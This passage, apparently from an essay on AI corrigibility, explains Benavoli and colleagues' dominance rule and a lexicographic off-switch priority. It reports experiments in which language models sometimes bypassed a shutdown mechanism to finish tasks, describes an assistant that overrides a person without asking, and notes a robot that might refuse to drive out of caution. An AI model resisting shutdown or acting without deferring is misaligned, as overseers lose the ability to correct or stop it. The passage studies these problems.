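If she has to choose, she gives the commute a weight w and quiet a weight 1 − w, and prefers the city when w is above one third. She has no settled weight, so each time someone asks, w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she chooses the city two thirds of the time. A Bradley-Terry learner fits this as a gap of about 0.69 in the city's favour and treats the other third of her answers as mistakes. A certainty-equivalent assistant would then move her to the city without asking, because it estimates that deferring to someone who makes so many mistakes is worth only 0.46.

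Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices of this sort make a rational person look error-prone, so a robot that ignores its own uncertainty will avoid that person's supervision. They call the usual way of collecting preferences for language models fundamentally flawed, because it makes people choose between two answers even when they consider them incomparable.

Their alternative is to let people say that neither option is better, and to learn a separate score for each respect. An assistant then acts on its own only if one option dominates, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It wouldn't move her to the flat in the table, but it could choose a city flat that scored 3 for commute and 2 for quiet. Under this rule, deferring to a rational person is never dominated. Benavoli and colleagues also show that a robot can learn two such scores from choices,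 though only up to changes that preserve the order of the options.

The rule was designed for a person with several goals, and the robot still uses ordinary probabilities to represent what it doesn't know. We could extend the rule to leftover ambiguity by scoring each option separately under each remaining candidate reward. Acting then scores (3, −2) and switching off scores (0, 0), so neither dominates. If acting scores (3, 1) instead, it dominates and the assistant goes ahead. The rule therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless ambiguity, and rescaling one of the candidate rewards doesn't affect the result.

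However, it doesn't give the assistant a reason to obey the switch. If the person allows the action half the time in either case, deferring scores (1.5, −1), which neither dominates nor is dominated by the other two options, so the assistant may defer or act. To make it defer, the designer has to add a default, such as leaving things as they are whenever no option dominates.

That default can sacrifice a lot of value. If acting is worth +3 with 99.9 percent probability and −2 with 0.1 percent probability, its expected value is 2.995, but it still doesn't dominate switching off. A single far-fetched candidate could therefore stop the assistant from doing anything useful. As with the minimax choice, excluding such candidates takes a judgment that the data can't supply.

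### Putting the switch first

Benavoli and colleagues suggest a strict order of priorities for the off switch. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages.

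A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction may not be enough to make the robot obey. If obeying is worth 10 and each unfinished task is worth 3, the robot obeys when it has three tasks left but not when it has four. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which it stops obeying. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic ranking, which compares options first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and uses task value only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the instruction. The same ranking makes the robot keep running when the person wants it to, so it has no incentive to cause its own shutdown.

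They recommend building this priority in, because the robot could easily learn the wrong rule from comparisons. For example, if the data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the robot may learn that shutting down is always good or always bad, depending on which case was more common. They leave how to implement such a ranking to future work. They also warn that strict priorities are harder to apply to vaguer rules. A robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

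Unlike the original argument for deferring, this one still works when the assistant has nothing left to learn. If acting is equally likely to be worth +3 or −2, the assistant switches off on request even though acting is worth 0.5 on average. If the person presses the switch at random half the time, obeying lowers that average to 0.25, but if she presses it only when the value is −2, obeying raises it to 1.5. The switch can't help if she doesn't know when to press it, and an assistant that acts on the wrong reward may give her no sign that anything is wrong.
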